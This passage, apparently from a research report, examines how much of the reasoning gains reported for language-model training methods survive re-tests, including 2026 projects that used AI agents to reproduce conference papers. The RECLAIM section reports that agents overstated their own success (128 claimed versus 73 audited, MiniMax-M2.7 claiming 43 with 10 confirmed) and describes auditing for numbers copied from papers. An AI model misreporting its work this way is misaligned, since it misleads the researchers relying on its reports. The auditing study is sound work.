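On mathematics, SFT followed by RLVR leads the best mixed-policy method by 3.8 points. Its average varied by only 0.3 points (one standard deviation) over three complete training runs, so seed noise is unlikely to explain the lead. LUFFY's reported 1.9-point gain over this baseline becomes a 6.9-point deficit, even using LUFFY's higher, published score. On other subjects, its 13.0-point lead becomes a 2.1-point deficit.

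SRFT still outperforms SFT followed by RLVR on other subjects, 62.5% to 59.9%. About three quarters of that lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions on which SRFT scored 46.4% to the other method's 40.6%. With only 198 questions, that difference could be due to chance.

By Limozin and colleagues' method of counting, the 500-step version takes about 14.5 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, more than twice LUFFY's 6.65 × 10¹⁹. The version with 50 steps and a higher learning rate is a better test at equal compute. It takes only 3.63 × 10¹⁹ operations and still beats every mixed-policy method on mathematics.

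The difference is much larger for Llama-3.1-8B. On the five mathematics benchmarks with scores for all the methods, SFT followed by RLVR averaged 43.7% and SFT alone averaged 33.9%. HPT was the best mixed-policy method, at 21.5%, and LUFFY scored 14.4%. Llama was pretrained on much less mathematics than Qwen, so it rarely solves a training problem before SFT. After SFT, it received about 60% of the possible reward at the start of RLVR, while its reward under LUFFY or ReLIFT never exceeded 30%. LUFFY also trains on fewer of R1's solutions, about 64,000 over 500 steps, compared with 138,000 in three passes of SFT.

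Yan and colleagues had presented Llama as a success for LUFFY because, with LUFFY, the model kept learning on hard problems where RLVR alone earned no reward. Both results can be true, since R1's solutions help a model that would otherwise learn nothing, but SFT is a more efficient way to train on them.

### Limits of the re-test and later evidence

Limozin and colleagues retrained each of the two methods with only one seed, and LUFFY's average came out 3.8 points below the published figure. Hochlehnert and colleagues had tested a released LUFFY model on MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, where it averaged 59.0%, compared with 60.8% as published and 57.2% for the retrained model. The published scores are therefore probably slightly too high. Three of the Llama scores in the comparison come from other papers, which used a simpler prompt.

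The corrected RLVR stage also included refinements from DAPO, such as asymmetric clipping, so the bug fixes may not account for the whole improvement. The SFT result does not depend on these refinements. SFT alone scores 52.2% on mathematics, above LUFFY, ReLIFT and Prefix-RFT but slightly below HPT and SRFT.

The optimizer bug doesn't affect LUFFY's reported 4.6-point gain over RLVR alone, because that baseline had no SFT stage. Limozin and colleagues did not re-test this gain, or test whether a mixed-policy method could further improve a model that had already received correct SFT. They trained only two models, both on mathematics.

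None of the five teams appears to have published a reply. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) suggests that a low learning rate may also have hurt the performance of SRFT's released model, so SRFT could score higher with better tuning. New methods are still compared with the old ones. *MOER* (2026), published six months after the re-test, includes an experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model that compares its new mixed-policy method only with LUFFY. The new method scores 45.9% and LUFFY 44.8%.

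Other teams have also found that better SFT changes the ranking. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) introduced a form of SFT that keeps the model's answers more varied. Followed by GRPO, it averaged 58.7%, compared with 53.7% for ordinary SFT followed by RLVR, and it beat LUFFY and Prefix-RFT. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that, contrary to common belief, SFT could carry over to new tasks better than reinforcement learning when it had a carefully mixed training set and as many sampled solutions as reinforcement learning used. Both sets of results come from the papers' own developers.

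### Which parts of GRPO help

Researchers have also published many variants of GRPO, usually reporting a gain over the original. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) instead removed parts of GRPO to see whether accuracy fell, in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* They trained three small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, using a method that adjusts about a tenth as many parameters as the full model has. The table gives average accuracy on five English-language mathematics benchmarks. The paper prints an average of 13.4 for the untrained Llama model, but that model's five scores average 17.2.

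| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| GRPO without clipping (RGRA) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| GRPO using only above-average answers | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| RGRA with raw rewards | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |
| SFT on the model's own best answers | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |

Removing clipping, the limit on how far one update can push a token's probability, did no harm. Across all nine benchmarks, including Chinese and science tests, RGRA beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons, lost nine and tied one. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time. The results support leaving clipping out for small models, but they don't show that doing so improves accuracy.

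Comparing each answer with the group's average was more important. RGRA did worse on all three models when it used raw rewards instead. Raw rewards are never negative, so training on them does not directly make wrong answers less likely. Carrino and colleagues conclude that learning from below-average answers is essential. That holds for the smallest model, which collapsed into very short answers within 20 steps when it learned only from good ones. The two larger models still improved on these benchmarks without negative feedback, though less than with GRPO.

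Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, compared the three algorithms by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. GRPO developed from PPO, and DAPO extends GRPO with additions such as dynamic sampling, which replaces groups of answers that are all right or all wrong because GRPO cannot learn from them. In Lian's test, dynamic sampling did not improve accuracy and made each training step over 25% slower.

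Lian suggests that dynamic sampling discards good answers and so reinforces worse ones. This is doubtful, because the groups it discards would not have changed the model. The result also comes from a small model on one game. DAPO's developers used the technique on a 32-billion-parameter model, and no comparably controlled test at that size seems to exist.

Accuracy improved when Lian raised the group size from two answers to four, but barely improved further with eight. A moderate penalty for drifting from the starting model worked best, and a strong one clearly lowered accuracy. Adding a reward for varied output to PPO also lowered accuracy.

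In Lian's experiments, DAPO without dynamic sampling scored highest on GSM8K, at 53.3%, against 50.8% for GRPO and 50.3% for PPO. These differences are small for a test of 1,319 questions. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) also found PPO and GRPO comparable in small reasoning experiments. Differences in how the model is tested matter more here than the choice of algorithm. Lian measured the untrained Qwen model at 48.4% on GSM8K, while Carrino and colleagues measured it at 61.1%, higher than any of Lian's trained models.

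## Mass reproduction of conference papers by AI agents, 2026

People planned and ran the re-tests described so far, each of which covered one family of methods. In 2026, several projects instead used AI agents, language models that can run commands and write code, to check hundreds or thousands of papers. Their headline success rates range from about 8% to 51%. These rates are hard to turn into an estimate of how often reasoning gains survive, because the projects cover machine learning as a whole and many failures came from missing files, a lack of compute or the agents themselves.

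### What the four projects counted

The largest project was a 19-day challenge to reproduce papers from the ICML 2026 conference. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran it with alphaXiv, a site for discussing papers. Abid reports the results in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. SAI, a company co-founded by University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, audited the 168 papers that ICML selected for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. The Chinese-language article *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026) describes that audit.

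The other two projects used papers from NeurIPS 2025. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had four agents try to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) introduced AuditOwl, which compares a paper with its released code.

| Project | Papers | What the agents did | Result |
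|---|---|---|---|
| ICML challenge | 2,226 | Tested a list of claims for each paper | At least one claim verified in 51% of papers, all claims in 12% |
| SAI | 168, with 105 completed reproductions | Re-ran experiments and compared them with the paper | More than 80% of claims reproduced in 8 papers |
| RECLAIM | 100 | Tried to reproduce one result per paper | 73 of 400 attempts succeeded |
| AuditOwl | 100 | Compared the code with the paper | Code found for every traced result in 8% of papers |

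In the challenge, 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks, which are public records of an agent's commands, code and results. Abid also reports that 23% of the papers had at least one falsified or contested claim. Some of these papers may also be among the 51% with a verified claim, so at least 26% had neither kind of claim. Missing code, data or model weights and small-scale tests account for many of the inconclusive cases. Participants chose which papers to test, so the 2,226 papers are not a random sample.

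Press accounts of the SAI audit agree that agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in 8, but they disagree on the total number of papers these counts are drawn from. 机器之心 gives the total as the 105 completed reproductions, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives it as the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The total of 92 is probably right, because it explains a further claim that 58 of 92 papers could not be reproduced (92 − 34 = 58). The agents reproduced 40% or less of the claims in each of those 58 papers, so they may still have reproduced some. The share of papers with more than 80% of their claims reproduced is similar under either total, at 7.6% of 105 or 8.7% of 92.

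The scores depend more on how SAI treated experiments that the agents never finished. The median score was 28% to 30% with these experiments included, and 42% to 50% without those that the agents had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Suppose a paper makes ten claims, and the agents reproduce three, fail to reproduce four and never test the other three. Its score is 30% (3/10) by the first method and 43% (3/7) by the second.

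### From a claim to a verdict

In the ICML challenge, each paper had a list of claims, typically about five. Participants gave their agents Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide with instructions to read the paper, test each claim on its own logbook page and publish the record. A language model called the Logbook Judge then judged each claim. Hugging Face awarded 2 points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, 1 for a "toy" test at reduced scale and none for anything else.

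One of the papers was *The Flexibility Trap*, about reasoning in diffusion language models. These models can fill in the words of an answer in any order, and the paper argues that this lets them avoid difficult decisions, so they explore fewer solutions. One of its five listed claims was that JustGRPO, a training method that uses standard GRPO, brings the diffusion model LLaDA-Instruct to 89.1% on GSM8K. To reproduce that result fully, an agent would have to train LLaDA-Instruct with GRPO and test it on GSM8K.

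In the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a participant called JIghomena tested a paper's claim of 89.1% by giving five MATH-500 questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, an unrelated commercial model. It got four right, and JIghomena described this 80% in the logbook as "directionally consistent" with the claim. JIghomena proposed a "toy" verdict for all five of the paper's claims, although the judge may not have agreed. The test involved no diffusion model and no training, so no score could have been evidence for or against the paper. JIghomena ran a similar test with ten questions for another paper, which was about making models run faster.

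RECLAIM leaves much less to the agent. Before any agent starts, Salunkhe and colleagues choose one target result per paper, from the least compute-intensive experiment that still supports the paper's central claim. They also set a tolerance and a compute budget. For SharpZO, a method for tuning the prompts of a model that links images and text, the target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The agent gets the paper, the target, and links to any released code, data and weights, but it has to work out the experimental settings itself.

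Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then audits the attempt and grades it from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction. The auditor traces every reported number to the command that produced it, and gives a zero if the agent copied the number from the paper. Three people also graded the attempts without seeing the auditor's scores. Their verdicts on which attempts were reproductions agreed fairly well with the auditor's (F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

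The audit is necessary because agents often misjudge their own work. They claimed success in 128 attempts, but only 73 attempts passed the audit. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, and the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most successful of the four agents, underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

### Why the agents failed

Salunkhe and colleagues also had a language model read the record of each attempt and label its outcome or the main reason it failed.

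| Outcome or main reason for failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the target | 76 |
| Rewrote the method without checking it against the paper | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Could not build or install the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
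| Reported a number that came with the released files | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

(One of the 73 successful attempts is labelled as measuring the wrong file.)

The 76 attempts that ran the right experiment but missed the published number are the most likely to be evidence against a paper. If we count only these and the 72 reproductions, agents reached the published number about half the time. But a miss does not show that the paper is wrong. Nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues cannot separate the agents' errors from the effects of random seeds and hardware.

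The agents caused most of the other failures. For seven papers, however, the released configuration file or model description gives a different setting from the paper, so an agent could follow one of them correctly and still get the wrong result. Some software packages were also unavailable for the processors in the researchers' cluster. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved one such problem by rebuilding the package from source, but MiniMax-M2.7 failed on several papers because of unavailable packages.

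Failed attempts in RECLAIM used only 29% of their compute budget on average, so a lack of compute does not explain the low success rate. For the papers with the largest budgets, 96 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor, agents used 6.2% of the available time and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. These papers may be more complicated, since they more often require a full training run.

In the ICML projects, compute was a more serious limit. SAI estimated that fully re-running an oral paper at Google Cloud's list prices would cost a median of about $8,900, and more than $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers. Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants in its challenge $20 each in computing credit, enough for ten hours on an H100 at the price Salunkhe and colleagues assume. Four of the oral papers cannot be fully re-run on any budget because they depend on models that are no longer available.

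The success rate also depends on the agent. From the same papers and files, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 results and MiniMax-M2.7 reproduced 10. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so RECLAIM doesn't show what the strongest agents could do. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter agent for replication. It outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks outside its training set, which suggests that even those models had room to improve.

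People have also done better than RECLAIM's agents. In a long-running effort published in 2019, a researcher reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code, while the best RECLAIM agent reproduced 15% of the papers that came without code. The papers and the standards for success differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the agents' failures were avoidable.

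A simple calculation shows why the failure rate is not the share of false results. Suppose that agents never reproduce a false result by accident. Then

reproduction rate = share of results that can be reproduced × agent's success rate on those results

Given DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of 27%, the share of results that can be reproduced could be anywhere from 27%, if the agent always succeeds on those results, to 100%, if it succeeds on 27% of them. If it succeeds half the time, the share is 54%. To narrow this down, researchers would need to test the agents on the same kinds of papers after people had reproduced them by hand.

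### Conflicting verdicts on the same claim

In the ICML challenge, independent attempts gave conflicting results for 242 papers. A user replying to ProCreations, the second-place participant, examined the public verdict files and found 405 claims in 240 papers that the judge model, GLM-5.2, had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Each claim had the same wording in both logbooks.

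One of these claims is a corollary in *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers*, a theoretical paper about training neural networks. The corollary covers values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 at 60 network widths and found that the balanced learning rates were a local maximum, contrary to the corollary. Another participant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. Because the judge assessed each logbook on its own evidence, it accepted ProCreations' as a falsification and the other participant's as a verification. If ProCreations' calculation is right, the corollary is false as stated, even though it holds for most of the values the other participant tried.

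Testing claims like this takes little computing power. Tang, who reproduced the same paper, used an ordinary processor for it and for several others. The scoring system encouraged participants to test many papers, and the top two together published 715 logbooks, more than a tenth of the total. The judge verified 87% of the claims in those logbooks. That high rate may partly reflect a preference for claims that are easy to check.

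A falsified claim can also be a minor one. In *Falsification logbook*, ProCreations used the paper's own numbers, without running a model, to declare false all six claims about REL, a test of relational reasoning in language models. One claim was that accuracy on part of the test drops by 45% as the problems become more complex. ProCreations calculated a drop of 26.13 percentage points, or 35.19% in relative terms. The published figure seems to be wrong, but accuracy still falls steeply. This reanalysis does not test whether the models would get the same scores again.

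Other falsifications exposed more serious mistakes. Abid mentions a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between the theory and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equal in length. Some researchers confirmed such errors in their papers and began correcting them. But further review disproved some of the claimed falsifications, so not all of the 23% of papers with a falsified or contested claim have a confirmed error.

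The challenge's rules let participants replace a paper's commercial model with a similar open one and still get credit for a full reproduction, as long as the model was not the paper's main contribution. Under this report's definitions, that is a replication on a different model. A participant who made this change could "falsify" a reasoning result that was correct for the original model. Tree of Thoughts, for example, beat voting on the Game of 24 with GPT-4 but lost to it with GPT-3.5.

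### When the code and the paper disagree

To avoid the cost of re-running experiments, AuditOwl uses an agent to compare a paper's claims with its code. A second pass tries to rule out mistaken findings. Iversen and colleagues could retrieve code for 87 of the 100 randomly chosen papers. AuditOwl found 609 discrepancies in those 87 papers, 388 of them of high or medium severity. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10.0% either incorrect or trivial.

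Most of the findings are therefore real, but this check does not measure how many problems AuditOwl missed. 程 reports that a similar tool based on GPT-5, which looks for objective errors in published papers, missed about 40% of real errors. It flagged at least one error in 99.2% of the papers it examined, and more than half of the errors were in mathematics and formulas. Errors are so common that finding one in a paper is little evidence that its main result is wrong.

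The discrepancies that AuditOwl found were mostly missing code and differences between what the paper describes and what the code does. SAI found a clear example of the second kind in a paper that reported its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters. The released model had 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. The paper's accuracy figures could still be correct, although the method is less parameter-efficient than reported. In another paper, a table of reliability scores depended on a judge model that was missing from the released code, so readers cannot check the scores, though they may still be correct.

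### A reproduced score can still have a bad baseline

Even if agents reproduced every score exactly, we would not know how many gains survive. RECLAIM's target for SharpZO is the method's accuracy, 79.42%, and the GSM8K claim for JustGRPO is an accuracy of 89.1%. Neither target includes the baseline score needed to calculate a gain. The table gives a made-up example of a published gain and two re-tests.

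| | Baseline | Method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published result | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| First re-test | 58 | 60 | 2 |
| Second re-test | 45 | 54 | 9 |

The first re-test reproduces the method's score exactly, but the gain falls to 2 points when the baseline is measured properly. The second misses the published score by 6 points and would probably count as a failure if only that score were checked, even though the retained gain is 0.9.

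The random-reward result is similar to the first re-test. An agent that followed the original instructions would probably find the same rise in accuracy, as Wu and colleagues did, and report a successful reproduction. It would not need to try the better prompt that makes the gain disappear.

Agents would also find it difficult to detect the faulty baselines behind LUFFY and other mixed-policy methods. An agent that installed the same version of DeepSpeed with the same settings would probably reproduce the low baseline score, and one that only compared the paper's text with its code would have no reason to suspect DeepSpeed.

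## How much of a reported gain remains

Each re-test described so far covers one family of methods, and there may be no published estimate that pools them. As a simple estimate, the median share of the reported gain that remained was 29% across 18 claims that have both a reported and a re-tested gain in percentage points, so a reported gain of 10 points typically shrank to about 3. In a larger set of 26 claims, 11 survived. These claims are not a random sample of reasoning papers, and the median for the whole literature could well be higher.

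### Reported and re-tested gains of six trained models

The most uniform data come from models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, because Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested them all under one protocol. Four teams trained the six models compared here:

- Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR on about 40,000 competition problems and raised the limit on answer length in stages.
- Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *FastCuRL*, used the same problems but grouped them by the length of the question, and needed about half as many training steps.
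- Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, trained the three Open-RS models for only 50 or 100 steps, at a cost of about $42.
- Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, trained STILL-3.

Each cell of the table gives the reported gain and then the gain in the April version of the re-test.

| Model | AIME'24 | AMC'23 | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
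|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 14.3 → 8.3 | 10.7 → 4.7 | 5.0 → 2.9 | 3.7 → 0.5 | 6.7 → 3.1 | 8.1 → 3.9 |
| FastCuRL | 14.3 → 7.6 | 11.3 → 7.3 | 5.2 → 3.0 | 5.1 → 0.3 | 7.1 → 4.1 | 8.6 → 4.5 |
| Open-RS1 | 1.2 → 0.2 | 7.1 → 3.5 | 1.0 → 0.2 | 2.5 → −0.1 | 9.1 → 0.8 | 4.2 → 0.9 |
| Open-RS2 | 1.2 → 2.6 | 17.1 → 1.5 | 2.6 → −0.8 | 4.0 → −1.3 | 9.1 → 1.3 | 6.8 → 0.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 17.9 → 1.0 | 9.6 → −2.3 | 1.6 → −0.7 | 0.3 → −1.9 | 8.0 → −0.6 | 7.5 → −0.9 |
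| STILL-3 | 10.7 → 6.0 | – | 1.4 → 1.7 | – | – | 6.1 → 3.9 |

Twenty-five of the 27 gains were smaller in the re-test. The October revision puts FastCuRL's average gain at 4.0 points and leaves the other rows unchanged. The FastCuRL row is for the first released version. Song and colleagues later reported a higher AIME'24 score, 49.6%, for a version the re-test does not cover.

### Low baselines and lucky scores

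DeepScaleR's average gain halved in the re-test because the untrained model scored 53.6%, up from 48.9% in the original report. DeepScaleR itself scored 57.5%, slightly higher than the 57.0% Luo and colleagues had reported. Luo and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Dang and Ngo all list the same five scores for the untrained model, so one set of low baseline scores enlarged the reported gains of five models.

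The gain on AIME'24 shrank because DeepScaleR's score fell from 43.1% in the original report to 37.0% in the re-test. The untrained model scored about the same in both, at 28.8% and 28.7%. Luo and colleagues tracked AIME'24 accuracy throughout training, so they may have released a version that happened to score well on it.

DeepScaleR kept more of its reported gain in a second uniform test. *AscentRL DeepSeek 1.5B*, the release page of a competing model, lists scores that imply DeepScaleR gains of 10.3 points on AIME'24, 10.0 on AMC'23, 4.4 on MATH500 and 4.7 on Minerva. Together these are 87% of the gains reported on those four benchmarks, compared with 49% in the standardized re-test. Much of the difference comes from AMC'23, where the untrained model scored 63.8% in one test and 71.5% in the other. DeepScaleR's gain is therefore real, but the share that remains could be anywhere from about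 half to nearly nine tenths.

The model card *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview Reproduce* also reports a repeat of the training, with the retrained model averaging 56.4%, close to the original's 57.0%. The recipe evidently worked again, but the card uses the same low baseline scores, so it does not help measure the gain.

Dang and Ngo tested their own Open-RS models but copied the other models' scores from earlier papers. On OlympiadBench, two of the Open-RS models scored 52.4%, 9.1 points above the copied baseline of 43.3%. In the standardized re-test, the untrained model also scored 52.4%.

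Dang and Ngo's AMC'23 results probably mix two versions of the test, one with 40 questions and one with 83. Three of the scores they copied (30.1%, 50.6% and 57.8%) match 25, 42 and 48 correct answers out of 83. Their own scores (70.0%, 80.0% and 72.5%) match 28, 32 and 29 out of 40. If the copied baseline of 62.9% comes from the longer version, Open-RS2's 17.1-point gain is partly due to the change of test.

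Chance and selection probably inflated the rest. The AIME'24 scores of the Open-RS models (30.0%, 30.0% and 46.7%) each correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 30, which is consistent with a single attempt per question. A single run on that exam has a standard deviation of about 6 points. Dang and Ngo also selected versions from early in training, when scores on AMC'23 and MATH500 peaked. Their abstract combines the best results of two different models, 80% on AMC'23 from Open-RS2 and 46.7% on AIME'24 from Open-RS3.

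The size of STILL-3's gain on AIME'24 depends on the prompt. Chen and colleagues reported a score of 39.3% when the prompt contained only the question, and 33.3% when it also asked the model to reason step by step and box its answer. Over a baseline of 28.7%, these scores are gains of 10.7 and 4.7 points. The re-test's 34.7% is close to the lower score.

### Eighteen retained gains

The next table adds the other claims, with all gains in percentage points. For the six models above, it lists average gains across the benchmarks used in both the original paper and the re-test.

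| Claim | Reported gain | Re-tested gain | Retained gain | Type of re-test | Survived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding "Let's think step by step" | 26.6 | 0 | 0 | Replication on newer models | no |
| Written reasoning over a direct answer, GSM8K | 30.3 | 50.0 | 1.65 | Replication on newer models | yes |
| EmotionPrompt, best phrase | 3.7 | 1 | 0.27 | Replication on newer models | no |
| Voting over a single answer, GSM8K | 17.9 | 11.5 | 0.64 | Replication with nine answers | yes |
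| Debate over a single answer, GSM8K | 8.0 | 6.3 | 0.79 | Replication on the full test | yes |
| Debate over voting, GSM8K | 4.0 | −5.2 | −1.30 | Replication with equal numbers of answers | no |
| Self-correction (RCI), GSM8K | 7 | −1.2 | −0.17 | Replication without the answer key | no |
| Adding "Wait", AIME'24 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 0.27 | Replication on other models | no |
| DeepScaleR | 8.1 | 3.9 | 0.48 | Replication, standardized test | yes |
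| FastCuRL | 8.6 | 4.5 | 0.52 | Replication, standardized test | yes |
| STILL-3 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 0.64 | Replication, standardized test | no |
| Open-RS1 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | Replication, standardized test | no |
| Open-RS2 | 6.8 | 0.7 | 0.10 | Replication, standardized test | no |
| Open-RS3 | 7.5 | −0.9 | −0.12 | Replication, standardized test | no |
| GRPO with correct rewards, MATH500 | 29.1 | 14.2 | 0.49 | Reanalysis with a corrected baseline | yes |
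| GRPO with random rewards, MATH500 | 21.4 | 6.5 | 0.30 | Reanalysis with a corrected baseline | no |
| SRFT over SFT | 6.2 | 2.1 | 0.34 | Published score, retrained baseline | no |
| LUFFY over SFT | 6.0 | −2.1 | −0.35 | Published score, retrained baseline | no |

EmotionPrompt's headline gain was a relative 115%. In points, the best phrase added 1.76, 5.08, 3.59, 3.60, 4.43 and 3.94 in the six rows of original scores given earlier, an average of 3.7. The two BIG-Bench rows use a normalized scale, so this average is only roughly a gain in accuracy. Vaugrante and colleagues report their average gain only as a whole number, 1, so the ratio of their gain to the original could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.40.

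The re-tested gain for "Wait" is the average gain across the four models to which Wu added the word twice: (1.7 + 2.3 + 3.3 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.8.

SRFT's reported margin over SFT is 6.2 points. When Limozin and colleagues retrained the SFT baseline with SRFT's own settings, it scored 48.3%, which would make the margin 7.6 points. The fraction of the gain that remains is 0.34 measured against the reported margin and 0.28 measured against the larger one.

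SRFT and random rewards have positive corrected gains, but they do not count as survivors because no independent team has measured either method together with a good baseline. Each method's score still comes from the team that proposed it.

The table omits LUFFY's claimed gain over SFT followed by RLVR. Its 1.9-point lead became a 6.9-point deficit, and the ratio of −3.6 is extreme because the reported gain was so small. The medians below are less affected by such ratios than an average would be.

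### Survival counts and medians

Counting how many claims survived does not require a reported gain in points, so the count can include eight more claims. Expert roles did not improve accuracy in the 2024 replication, and re-reading helped only two of six models, so neither claim counts as surviving here. The Tree of Thoughts claim survived with GPT-4 on the Game of 24.

The other five claims are about trained models. A claim survives if the standardized re-test found at least one gain with p < .01 for its model. II-Thought survived with two such gains, while Light-R1 had none. Oat-Zero, LIMR and Open Reasoner Zero, all trained from base models, clearly survived.

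| Kind of method | Survived | Retained gains in order | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1 of 5 | 0, 0.27, 1.65 | 0.27 |
| Several calls per question | 3 of 6 | −1.30, −0.17, 0.27, 0.64, 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Further training of distilled models | 3 of 8 | −0.12, 0.10, 0.22, 0.48, 0.52, 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Reinforcement learning from a base model | 4 of 5 | 0.30, 0.49 | 0.40 |
| SFT and RLVR in a single stage | 0 of 2 | −0.35, 0.34 | about 0 |
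| All | 11 of 26 | all 18 | 0.29 |

The median for all 18 claims is 0.285, the average of the middle two values, 0.27 and 0.30. The survival rate is 11 out of 26, or 42%.

The median for each kind of method is based on only two to six numbers, so the differences between medians mean little. The survival counts differ more. Most gains over base models survived, but most gains over models that already reasoned well did not.

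Even the overall median is imprecise. If the 18 ratios were independent draws from one large population, the range from the fifth lowest (0) to the fifth highest (0.52) would contain the population's median about 97% of the time. The ratios are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

For the six surviving gains with a ratio of replicated to reported size, the median ratio is 0.58 (the average of the middle two, 0.52 and 0.64). Even gains that survive replication therefore usually lose much of their size. The exception is written reasoning, which helped newer models more on GSM8K than it helped the original model.

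The number of gains that survive depends on the threshold. STILL-3's 6.0-point gain on AIME'24 is 2.6 standard errors from zero if only the variation between seeds is counted, so it would survive that looser test, but it did not reach p < .01 in the question-by-question comparison.

### Recomputing without the most influential cases

The table gives the overall median after various changes to the data.

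| Change | Median retained gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29 |
| Leave out the highest and lowest ratios | 0.29 |
| Leave out the three Open-RS models | 0.34 |
| Leave out all six models from the standardized re-test | 0.29 |
| Leave out all claims about models built on Qwen2.5 | 0.27 |
| Use only AIME'24 for the six models | 0.32 |
| Re-test the step-by-step sentence on text-davinci-003 | 0.32 |
| Give the untrained model its best prompt in the random-reward case | 0.27 |

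No single case has much effect on the median, because changing one ratio can shift the middle of the list by at most one place. The step-by-step sentence produced 1.2 times its reported arithmetic gain on text-davinci-003 and none of that gain in the 2024 replication, but the median is nearly the same with either ratio.

The gaps in the list are more important. The list has no ratios for Oat-Zero, LIMR, Open Reasoner Zero, II-Thought and Light-R1, and the first three had large gains on MATH500 in the April re-test (15.1, 12.2 and 19.3 points). LIMR's ratio on that benchmark would be below 0.30 only if LIMR had reported a gain of more than 40 points, which is unlikely for a model that starts at 64%. Oat-Zero and Open Reasoner Zero would have had to report even larger gains.

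If these three ratios are high and the two unknown ones are low, the median of all 23 is 0.30. If all five new ratios are above 0.48, the median is 0.48. A range of about 0.3 to 0.5 is therefore a more reasonable estimate for this set of methods than 0.29 alone.

### Biases in the estimate

The largest bias probably comes from how researchers choose what to re-test. They are more likely to re-test claims that look suspicious or are famous, and famous claims often became famous because their gains were unusually large. Both tendencies make the retained gain lower than it would be for an ordinary paper. For example, Chandak and colleagues picked widely shared papers with surprising results, and Limozin and colleagues examined methods that shared a suspect baseline.

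The standardized re-test is less selective, and the models added to it later did better. Seven of the nine other reinforcement-learning models from the October version had at least one significant gain (ZR1, DisCO, Nemotron-RR, Skywork-OR1, Sky-T1, LUFFY-Zero and DAPO), while Sky-T1-mini and INTELLECT-2 had none. Adding these nine raises the survival rate from 42% to 51% (18 of 35). Gains also survived for most of the SFT models trained on reasoning traces, so including them would raise the rate further.

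Eleven of the 18 ratios are for models built on Qwen2.5, and six of those use the same measurement of one untrained model. If that measurement is a few points too high, all six retained gains are too low. The other uniform test of DeepScaleR suggests the measurement could be too high on AMC'23, but not on MATH500, where the untrained model scored 84.9% in both tests.

Newer models have less room for improvement, which lowers the ratios for prompts. On GSM8K, even a perfect prompt could add only 6.6 points to GPT-4o-mini's score, or 0.22 of the 30.3-point gain originally reported. A low ratio in such a case is weak evidence about whether the original experiment was sound.

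Other re-tests changed the baseline and therefore the question being tested. For example, debate was compared with voting instead of a single answer. The median would be 0.30 without that comparison, so including it has little effect on the estimate, though it greatly affects what someone would conclude about debate.

### Comparison with psychology

In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported that effects in its replications of published studies were about half their original size on average. In SCORE's more recent replications, the median correlation fell to 42% of its original size. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), which used a language model to reanalyse published studies, found that results matched the originals more often when the model had the original data than when it had data from a replication.

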